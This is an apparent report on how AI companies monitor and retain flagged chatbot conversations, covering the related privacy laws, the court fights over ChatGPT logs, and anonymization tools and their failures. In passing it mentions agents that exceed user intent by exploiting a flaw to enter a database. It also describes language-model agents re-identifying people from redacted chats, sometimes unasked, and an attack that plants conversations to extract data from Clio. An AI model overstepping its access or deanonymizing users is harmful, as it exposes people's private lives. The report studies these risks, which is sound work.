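OpenAI took the opposite position on August 19, when it previewed Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models. Both companies wanted to monitor across interactions, but they disagreed about who should hold the text. On August 20, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule.

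Anthropic announced a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped design it, including members of a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security cautioned that these customers were large buyers who had chosen to take part, not a sample of the whole market. Nobody in the announcement spoke for researchers or for the employees and clients whose words are in the logs.

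Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR), so Anthropic went without stored text from them that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. It may have judged that large, identifiable businesses posed less risk than other users, or it may have given way to commercial pressure. Either way, the exemption weakens the claim that the models couldn't operate safely without 30 days of text from every customer.

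Both systems are now past the announcement stage. Anthropic opened a public beta in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Customers can use it directly through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's cloud to follow. On Bedrock, the temporary exemption ends on December 31, 2026. ZDR customers whom Anthropic hasn't declared eligible for the exemption are still subject to the 30-day rule.

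OpenAI's developer guide now lists Private Safety Processing among the retention controls, and a separate guide explains how to set it up. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and the developer guide now refers customers to that paper's appendix for details of Private Retention.

### How the two monitoring systems work

Both systems put automated monitoring between the customer's text and the AI company's staff, but they differ in how much the company learns when the monitoring finds a problem.

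| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the text | The customer's storage, or encrypted storage at OpenAI | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this option |
| Encryption keys | The customer controls them | The customer can use its own |
| Alert to the customer | Full alert | "Safety Case" without prompts or responses |
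| What the AI company's staff see | Category and severity, plus anything the customer shares | No conversation content |
| Who investigates | The customer, with OpenAI deciding on enforcement | The customer's own staff |

When OpenAI's system raises an alert, OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can look up the conversation in its own records and may send the text to OpenAI with an appeal or to support an investigation into confirmed abuse.

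Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. It can also detect agents that go beyond what the user intended, such as by exploiting a software flaw to enter a database. The resulting Safety Case goes to the customer's security team, which can feed it into the alert system it uses for other threats. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy of the text after transferring it to the customer's storage.

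Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review, so two companies using the same model may have different arrangements. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it in Google-managed deployments. In both cases, all the data stays within that company's systems. A researcher who wanted to study alerts from these deployments might have to approach Amazon or Google instead of Anthropic.

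Reports differ on how long the text has to stay available. DeepLearning.AI reported in September that Anthropic would keep the 30-day requirement and change only where the data is stored. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers would follow their own retention policies. Anthropic hadn't disclosed how long its rolling window was. If every customer sets its own period, two customers' records of the same attack could disappear months apart.

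The privacy protection is meant to keep employees from reading the text, but the AI company's software still has to decrypt and read it to detect misuse. DeepLearning.AI noted in early September that neither company had explained this step in detail or published an independent audit. Gogia thought OpenAI's design was feasible but would be hard to verify. Even a customer who controls the storage and the keys has to trust the software that uses them.

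Anthropic also doesn't use the stored conversations to train its classifiers. This will reassure customers, but it makes the classifiers harder to improve. When a bank's security team finds that an alert was false, Anthropic can't use the conversation to correct the classifier, and other customers may get the same false alert. The team could describe the error without sending the text, but that would take someone's time.

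OpenAI makes one exception for child sexual abuse images. It scans images and files when customers submit them, and if a classifier detects possible abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's retention arrangement. It cites a legal duty to report such material, which it says also applies to other AI companies. The exception doesn't cover written descriptions of abuse, which are treated like other text. An innocent photograph that triggers the classifier can reach a human reviewer.

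### What researchers can still obtain

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may have no flagged text to give researchers, only alerts. Thousands of separate businesses would store the full text. Researchers could count the alerts, but to calculate rates they would also need to know how much traffic OpenAI had monitored.

Those businesses have little reason to help. A bank gains nothing by revealing that an employee tried to commit fraud with an AI model, and it may have promised clients that no outsider would read their information. If a new method of attack produces 200 alerts at 150 companies, and one company in ten agrees to take part in a study, the researcher can expect to see about 20 of the alerts. These will probably come from companies with less to hide or better security teams, so they would be less informative than 20 alerts chosen at random.

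A single customer may not have enough evidence to recognise an attack that affects several customers. If a criminal uses stolen credentials from five companies, each company's logs contain only part of the operation. An AI company can compare its alerts across customers, but if it receives only "cyber, high severity" five times, it can't easily tell one coordinated attack from five unrelated ones. Adding a technical description of the method to each alert would help, but a detailed description could reveal information about the customer.

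This loss matters more with agents. Much agentic use happens inside businesses, and if businesses hold their own records, outsiders lose access to them. Sheahan and Carroll found that public conversations substitute least well for this kind of private data. Ordinary chatbot research is less affected because these arrangements don't cover consumer plans.

Alerts without text have the advantage for research that AI companies can publish them with less risk to privacy. If companies published monthly totals by category and severity, along with the number of requests monitored and the classifier version, outsiders could see whether a kind of misuse was becoming more common. The companies would still have to combine or withhold very small counts, since a single severe alert from a named industry might point to one customer. The totals would also include false positives, which outsiders couldn't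 separate from real misuse.

### Short and long retention

The best argument for deleting records early is that nobody can steal, demand or misuse text that no longer exists. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never kept their data. An AI company may also change its definitions and judge a conversation two years later under rules that did not apply when the user wrote it.

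Long retention also mostly affects people who did nothing wrong. If the provider in the earlier worked example handled its 10 million conversations every day and kept flagged text for 30 days, it would have about 3.3 million flagged conversations stored at any time. If it kept the text for two years, it would have about 80 million, of which 73 million would be harmless, and a single breach could expose 24 times as many conversations.

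The best argument for keeping records longer is that people often don't learn which ones matter until much later. A 30-day record of Adam Raine's chats, for example, would have covered only the end of them. Early deletion can also protect a company from embarrassment, but a customer or AI company that keeps nothing can't later show what its system did.

Keeping flagged interactions longer also makes estimates of rare harms more precise. If a severe type of misuse occurs twice a month, a 30-day archive contains about two cases and a two-year archive about 48. If the cases occur independently, the standard error is about 71% of the estimated rate with two cases and 14% with 48. The older cases may involve models that people no longer use, so they are better evidence of what users attempt than of how current models respond.

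These arguments allow different records to have different retention periods. To detect fast attacks, a provider needs recent traffic from everyone but can delete most of it after a few weeks. Research on rare, severe harms requires keeping a small number of cases for years. To measure how often flags are wrong, researchers also need some harmless conversations, but in the worked example a random sample of about 3,000 flagged conversations would be enough. Keeping all 109,400 for two years would add little to that estimate and expose far more people.

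## Laws that require deletion and laws that require preservation

When AI companies decide how long to keep conversations, they have to consider the law as well as detection and research. Privacy laws in the EU and many US states require them to delete personal data they no longer need. Other laws require them to keep certain records, and a court hearing a lawsuit can order them to keep far more. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations its users had deleted, and later ordered it to give 20 million other chats to its opponents' lawyers.

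### What the GDPR allows a company to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, which includes most chat logs linked to an account. It also binds American companies that offer services in the EU. Under Article 5, a company must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways (purpose limitation). It must hold no more than those purposes require (data minimisation), and it can't keep the data in identifiable form longer than necessary (storage limitation).

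The regulation doesn't give a number of days. A company that keeps flagged text for two years to enforce its rules must be able to justify two years instead of, say, six months. Keeping a conversation that long is harder to justify once a reviewer has found it harmless.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims. It may also keep the flagged copy of a chat the user has deleted if it still has a valid reason.

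Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religion or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Chat logs often contain both kinds of data. A user's consent doesn't cover other people they mention, such as a sister whose depression they describe.

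Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company can process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. It is unclear whether a classifier's label such as "attempted fraud" counts as data about an offence. If it does, a company needs specific legal authority to keep such labels linked to named accounts.

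The GDPR relaxes several of its rules for research. Article 5(1)(b) treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, so a company that collected logs to detect abuse can reuse them for research on abuse. Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage if the company processes the data solely for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. A company can also refuse an erasure request if deleting the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

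These concessions depend on the safeguards in Article 89, which include pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes). Researchers must use data that no longer identifies anyone if they can do the work with it.

For flagged interactions, the most important word in these provisions is "solely". If a company keeps a conversation for five years under the research exception, it can't use it in the fourth year to ban the user. Enforcement would need a separate justification, probably with a shorter retention period. A company that wants both uses therefore needs one store that its enforcement staff can search by account and another that nobody can use against the people whose conversations it holds.

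The research provisions also don't give outsiders a right to access data. A university that receives logs and decides how to study them needs its own legal basis, plus an Article 9 exception for the sensitive parts. Article 9's research exception applies only where EU or national law authorises the work, so the same study could be lawful in one member state and not in another. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) partly fills the gap in access rights for the largest services.

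A company's own safety research may qualify for the GDPR's concessions for scientific research, since recital 159 counts technological development and privately funded work as such research. The regulation doesn't cover fully anonymous data, but free text is hard to make anonymous.

### State privacy laws in the United States

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to have their personal information deleted and prohibits businesses from keeping it longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. A business can refuse to delete data that it needs for security or to meet a legal obligation. It can also refuse to delete data that it needs for public or peer-reviewed research, but only if the person has given informed consent. People who try to misuse a chatbot are unlikely to consent, so the research exception won't cover much of an archive of flagged conversations.

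Virginia's law instead exempts research in the public interest if an institutional review board (a committee that approves studies on people) or a similar independent body approves and monitors it. This suits studies of misuse better, because researchers don't have to ask the people they are studying for permission.

Some states are stricter. Since April 2026, Maryland has limited the collection of personal data to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product a person asked for, and sensitive data to what is strictly necessary. Washington's My Health My Data Act gives people the right to have their health data deleted, and companies have at most six months to remove it from archives and backups. That law could cover conversations about self-harm, which are the kind of record that researchers studying slow harms most need.

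### Records that companies have to keep

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI used to screen job applicants, grade exams or assess creditworthiness. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

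These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and from August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

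Even then, the act will probably preserve few flagged chats. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because someone asks it for malware. Article 12 also requires a record of events that help identify risks, but doesn't specify that the record must include the text of prompts and responses, so a hiring tool might comply by logging only times, model versions and errors.

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although they don't have to search for it. Since the REPORT Act of 2024, providers must preserve the contents of each report for one year, up from 90 days. They can choose to keep the material longer to help prevent child exploitation. They must store it securely and limit which employees can see it, so outside researchers are unlikely to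 be able to study it.

Police can also ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order.

Legal holds cover a wider range of records. In US civil cases, a party must preserve relevant evidence and stop routinely deleting it once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. If the party loses electronic evidence for good because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the court to order measures that repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

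### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of the newspaper's articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, which a federal court in New York has combined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that it was deleting many chats. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if the user had requested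 deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used the API without zero data retention (ZDR), but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, said OpenAI had to keep preserving the logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

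For European users, the order conflicted with the right to erasure. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers duties under the law of the EU or its member states, not American court orders. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, which has no such limit. But it would have had to argue that it needed the chats of millions of uninvolved people for a copyright case.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. In October, OpenAI said on Lightcap's page that it would keep storing some data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The plaintiffs had not received this data.

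A long hold can greatly enlarge an archive designed to keep conversations for 30 days. If the provider in the earlier worked example, with 109,400 flagged conversations a day, came under a hold for the same 136 days, its archive would grow from about 3.3 million flagged conversations to 18 million.

### The 20 million chats

The second dispute was about what OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The 20 million came from chats OpenAI had retained, not from the deleted chats under the hold. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about whether the publishers would receive the whole sample or only the conversations related to their work.

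In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) proposed a compromise in which the parties would search the sample for keywords and for strings of words matching the publishers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over the matches. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. For the rest, the parties would use classifier labels and other data that didn't include the conversations' text. A researcher could use the same arrangement to count types of conversation and read only a few.

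OpenAI argued that the people who wrote the chats were not parties to the case and had no opportunity to object, and that removing names doesn't remove private matters such as someone's finances, immigration status or unpublished journalism. It called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users. In a letter to Wang, the *Times* and the other news publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext for withholding evidence.

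In a second *Order*, issued in November 2025, Wang required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She found that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing protective order, which restricts the use of evidence, were not enough to protect users. She also pointed to a California case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered to produce that sample, so the California court never had to weigh the privacy of Anthropic's users.

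Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026, for reasons summarised in National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Stein found that chats that didn't copy the publishers' work were still relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Stein also found that users' privacy was adequately protected, because the sample held only 20 million of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI was removing identifying information from the sample, and the protective order covered it. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein held that the case was different because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

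The last argument is the weakest, because someone who shares a medical worry with a chatbot hasn't agreed to share it with a newspaper's lawyers. But Stein was reviewing a magistrate judge's decision, which he could overturn only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as finding it neither. His ruling therefore shows that a court may order such a disclosure without showing that every court should.

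In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to make a larger disclosure of 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers have since asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. In their July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations and kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history".

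In October, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). As of November 2, the court had not decided whether either side could win without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

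### Outside readers under court protection

The case shows that outsiders can examine very large numbers of private chats under legal and technical restrictions. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the *Times* from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case. However, these restrictions protect evidence in a lawsuit, while safety researchers would need to publish results. A court also has no reason to consider whether researchers' questions justify reading the chats.

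The publishers requested logs in May 2024 but did not receive the first version of the sample until December 2025. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, but the plaintiffs complained that it still hid their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

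At the same time, OpenAI said that its de-identification process left private details in the text. Both complaints can be right, because software can remove a newspaper's name but miss a description of someone's illness. In this case, a judge could order OpenAI to redo the work. Researchers in a voluntary programme would need a similar way to challenge bad redactions.

Deletion also affected the sample. The plaintiffs reported that OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had since deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Conversations that users delete may well differ from those they keep. If the roughly 1.7 million missing originals had been ten times as likely to contain copied text as the rest, the expert's count would have been about 43 instead of 24. A company can avoid this problem by copying the selected records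 as soon as it draws the sample.

Even with a court involved, ChatGPT users had less protection than the *Times*. The newspaper resisted handing over its own chats with OpenAI's models, which it had used in its work, partly by citing the privilege that protects reporters' work. Wang refused to order the newspaper to hand them over. The ChatGPT users may have had equally good reasons for confidentiality, but they had no lawyers in the case to present them.

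### Can police and litigants demand a research archive?

The strongest legal objection to a research archive is that it creates evidence that other people can use in legal disputes. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that by June 2023 the company had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations, which they connect to Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how its models reproduced copyrighted text. OpenAI fought to keep this dataset out of the case, but the court ordered it to produce the conversations.

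Police might find an archive of flagged interactions especially useful because a classifier has already picked out the suspicious conversations. But 91% of the flagged conversations in the earlier worked example were harmless, so a demand for everyone whose chats triggered the "cyber misuse" classifier would mostly expose people who had done nothing wrong. In a similar search, American police used a warrant to make Google identify people who had searched for a particular address, and Colorado's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the resulting evidence in *People v. Seymour* (2023).

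Under the US Stored Communications Act, police generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of stored messages, and service providers can't give them to private litigants. It is unclear how far this protection extends to chatbot conversations. Either way, a research archive increases the risk of disclosure only for records that the company would otherwise have deleted, so a small random sample adds little risk.

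One reply to the objection is to delete records quickly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* suggests that OpenAI might have avoided its privacy problem by collecting less data and keeping it for less time. This works for records deleted before a dispute begins. But once the company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records, and a short retention period doesn't limit how long it must keep them.

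A company could also store the research archive separately. This lets fewer employees read it and helps the company meet the GDPR's requirement to use it only for research. But a litigant can demand any relevant records in the company's "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are stored. If a university holds the archive instead, the litigant can subpoena the university. Transferring the records helps only if the company gives up its right to get them back and the university has better legal protection.

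A promise of confidentiality may not protect records from a subpoena. Researchers at Boston College had interviewed former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups, who expected their interviews to stay secret until their deaths. British police investigating a murder obtained subpoenas for the recordings through the US government. In 2013 a federal appeals court reduced the number of interviews the college had to surrender from 85 to 11, but didn't recognise a privilege that would have protected them all.

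A certificate of confidentiality offers much stronger protection. Section 241(d) of title 42 of the US Code provides these certificates for biomedical, behavioural and other research that collects sensitive, identifiable information. Researchers must not disclose the information in any civil, criminal or legislative proceeding without the person's consent, and nobody can use it as evidence there. The section covers data with even a very small risk of re-identification, so it could include chat logs without names. In 1973, New York's highest court ruled under an older law of this kind that a methadone clinic didn't have to give photographs of its patients to police investigating a murder.

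Federally funded research gets the protection automatically. Other researchers can apply for it, but the health department doesn't have to grant it. A study of suicidal conversations would fit the programme much better than a study of cyberattacks. Researchers can still make disclosures that other laws require, such as reports of child abuse.

The certificate's main weakness is that it protects only information collected for research. If the company keeps the same conversation in its abuse-monitoring log, a litigant or the police can ask the company for that copy instead. The certificate therefore works best after the company has deleted its copy on the normal schedule, or if people can no longer use the university's data to find that copy.

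If Congress extended the privilege to companies' archives, a company facing a lawsuit over a user's death could claim that the most damaging conversations were research records, and the family might never see them. Protecting only the copy that independent researchers hold would avoid this, as long as the company still had to preserve the original.

Giving outsiders access to chats can also lead to lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users allege OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because outside companies review conversations without users' consent. A privilege against subpoenas wouldn't address that complaint. A company that plans to show chats to researchers would need to tell users beforehand.

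## Removing identities from conversations, and how well it works

Before a company lets outsiders study its conversations, it can remove details that could identify the people who wrote them. The methods range from masking names to publishing only statistics with random noise added. Methods that protect people better also remove more of what safety researchers need.

Suppose a user writes: "I'm Dana Reyes, the only large-animal vet on the island. Write a firm email to Tom Hale at the dairy, who owes me for the March anthrax vaccinations." A classifier for biological weapons wrongly flags the message because of the word "anthrax". The two names are direct identifiers, because each can identify a person on its own. The job, the island and the dairy are indirect identifiers, which can identify someone in combination. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that three indirect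 identifiers (ZIP code, birth date and gender) were enough to single out 87% of Americans.

### Masking names and numbers

Masking software replaces each identifier it finds with a label. The vet's message would begin "I'm PERSON, the only large-animal vet on the island." Older tools search for fixed patterns, such as the usual format of a phone number, while newer ones use language models that also take the surrounding words into account.

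OpenAI released a masking model called Privacy Filter in April 2026 and uses a version of it internally. It can run on a laptop, so a company can mask text before sending it anywhere. It looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In a sample business email on OpenAI's website, it masks the names and contact details, but also the launch date of a product.

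In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reported that Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal information in a standard set of synthetic texts. But one conversation can contain many identifiers. If the software missed each identifier independently 2% of the time, 18% of conversations with ten identifiers would still contain at least one after filtering.

The filter did much worse in OpenAI's harder tests. It found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those without such a clue. Across all eight categories, it found 58% of the personal information that had no clue, and it found 63% when the text had unusual spacing. Its results also varied by language, from 93% in Portuguese to 80% in Hausa. The filter can also mask too much. In a test on software code, about a quarter of the text it marked as secrets wasn't secret, so it could damage records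 of attempted cyberattacks.

Even perfect masking of these categories would leave descriptions such as "the only large-animal vet on the island", which could still identify someone. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool". *RAT-Bench* (2026) tested masking and rewriting tools by how easily a language model could identify people from the remaining text, and found that even the best tools were far from perfect. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) explains that a tool fails RAT-Bench's standard if it leaves a direct identifier or if the remaining clues give an attacker more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person.

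### Identifying people from the text that remains

People have long been able to re-identify supposedly anonymous records. In 2006, reporters identified a woman in Georgia from web searches that AOL had published under a number instead of her name. Re-identification used to take time and skill, which protected most people, but language models that can search the web have made it much easier.

In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews that an AI had conducted with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. A language model with web search linked six of them to specific publications, some of which had a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the scientists had admitted to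 doubts about their technical skills or criticised their colleagues, so identification could harm them. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to have the raw transcripts published and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues later used software to try to identify the people in 33 of the scientists' interviews (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). They judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. They had no list of the participants, so they checked the matches by hand.

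The researchers ran a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of its guesses were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers cautioned that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

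Most chatbot users also leave less text than someone with years of forum posts. In the WildChat data used by *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), the median conversation has only 45 words, and users have about seven conversations each on average, so the 67% success rate doesn't apply directly to chat logs. But researchers need long, linked histories to study harms that develop slowly, and those histories look much more like forum profiles. Even a short chat can reveal who wrote it if it is in an uncommon language.

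*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could also identify specific people from redacted records of their conversations with AI. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone. A well-meaning researcher who uses an agent to analyse chat logs could therefore identify someone by accident. Ko, Jeong and colleagues also repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. With the least data, agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

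These risks grow after a release. Li pointed out that some scientists who were still unidentifiable had papers under review, so their interviews would become easier to match once the papers appeared. A company can't recall a dataset that people have already downloaded, and better models will be able to search it again.

### Rewriting and summarising

A language model can go further and rewrite the text. It might change the vet's message to "A rural vet wants to collect payment for livestock vaccinations" or summarise it as "The user asked for help with an unpaid bill." *RAT-Bench* found that tools built on large language models generally balanced privacy and usefulness better than simpler tools, but needed more computing power.

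Rewriting may remove the facts that show whether a flag was correct. With the shorter summary, a researcher couldn't tell that the request mentioned anthrax or that a vet had a good reason to mention it. The details that identify the user also show that the user is innocent. Rewriting also changes the exact wording, and a small change in phrasing can decide whether a jailbreak works.

A rewriting model can also leave private details in. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had small models summarise 100 invented medical chats and told them to leave out personal information. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries still included the person's disease in 49% of cases, gender in 53% and age in 22%. None of these details alone would identify most people, but together they could confirm a guess by someone who already knew something about the person.

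### Synthetic conversations

A company can also give researchers invented conversations that resemble the real ones. In one method, it lists the topics that people discuss, has a model divide each into narrower topics, and has the model write a conversation on each narrower one, so no real person wrote the text. If the company instead trains a model on real logs and has it generate similar ones, the model may memorise and repeat passages from those logs.

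In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues used the first method at Anthropic to generate about 39,000 conversations in 15 languages, half of them on harmful subjects. They thought the harmful conversations were probably lower in quality because the model tended to avoid writing them. Synthetic data may therefore be weakest on the subjects that matter most for safety.

Synthetic conversations are useful for testing software and for training researchers before they see real logs. But they can't show how often a harm occurs, since the company chooses how many examples of each kind to generate. They are also unlikely to reveal a kind of misuse that nobody knew to include.

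### Grouping conversations with minimum sizes

Instead of releasing individual conversations, a company can sort them into groups, describe each group, and discard the small ones. This resembles *k*-anonymity, a standard under which each record must look the same as at least *k* − 1 others. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to do this with Claude conversations. The 2024 version had four main steps:

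1. Extract: Claude 3 Haiku read each conversation and answered questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions were to leave out names and other private information.
2. Cluster: Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and put similar answers in the same group. Clio discarded groups with too few accounts or too few conversations, though the paper didn't give the minimum sizes.
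3. Summarise: A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a sample of the answers in each group, along with answers from nearby groups for contrast. It then wrote a short title and a two-sentence description.
4. Audit: A model rated each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removed groups whose descriptions contained private information.

The vet's message might be grouped with thousands of others under the title "Draft payment reminders for small businesses". An analyst would see only the group's title, description and size.

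Anthropic tested Clio on synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of the ordinary conversations to the right broad topic, but only 84% of the harmful ones. The difference may be partly due to the poorer quality of the harmful examples and overlap between their topics. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49.

To measure privacy, Anthropic had a model rate 5,000 real conversations on the same five-point scale at different stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the extracted answers and none of the group descriptions. The model had correctly classified 98% of a set of difficult test examples. But Claude both removed the private information and checked whether any was left, so both steps could miss the same information, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged.

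Clio was good at finding common mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. It showed that they often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and harmless requests for help with job applications, and that they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A researcher could learn this without reading any individual's conversation.

### Tests of Clio since 2024

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it ran studies for three outside research groups, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only grouped results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded research question can produce misleading groupings, and that nobody can read the conversations to discover the mistake.

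Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the specialists identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which would also hide more of the less common behaviour.

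Annamalai and colleagues tested a different threat, in which an attacker adds conversations to influence what the system publishes. They ran a local copy of Clio on real conversations from WildChat and invented medical chats, which served as the targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. With Claude models and about 1,000 conversations, the best version of the attack succeeded for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guesses made without Clio's results. In another version, the attacker guessed only after finding the answer in those results, which happened for 17% of targets, and every guess was right.

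The attack became much less effective with more data. With 100,000 conversations, it revealed the disease of only two of the 100 targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical, because it announces the period a study covers only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The Imperial specialists couldn't have tested this attack with results from a study that had already finished. The outside studies were probably safe from it, but their safety depended on secrecy and scale, which don't give a mathematical guarantee.

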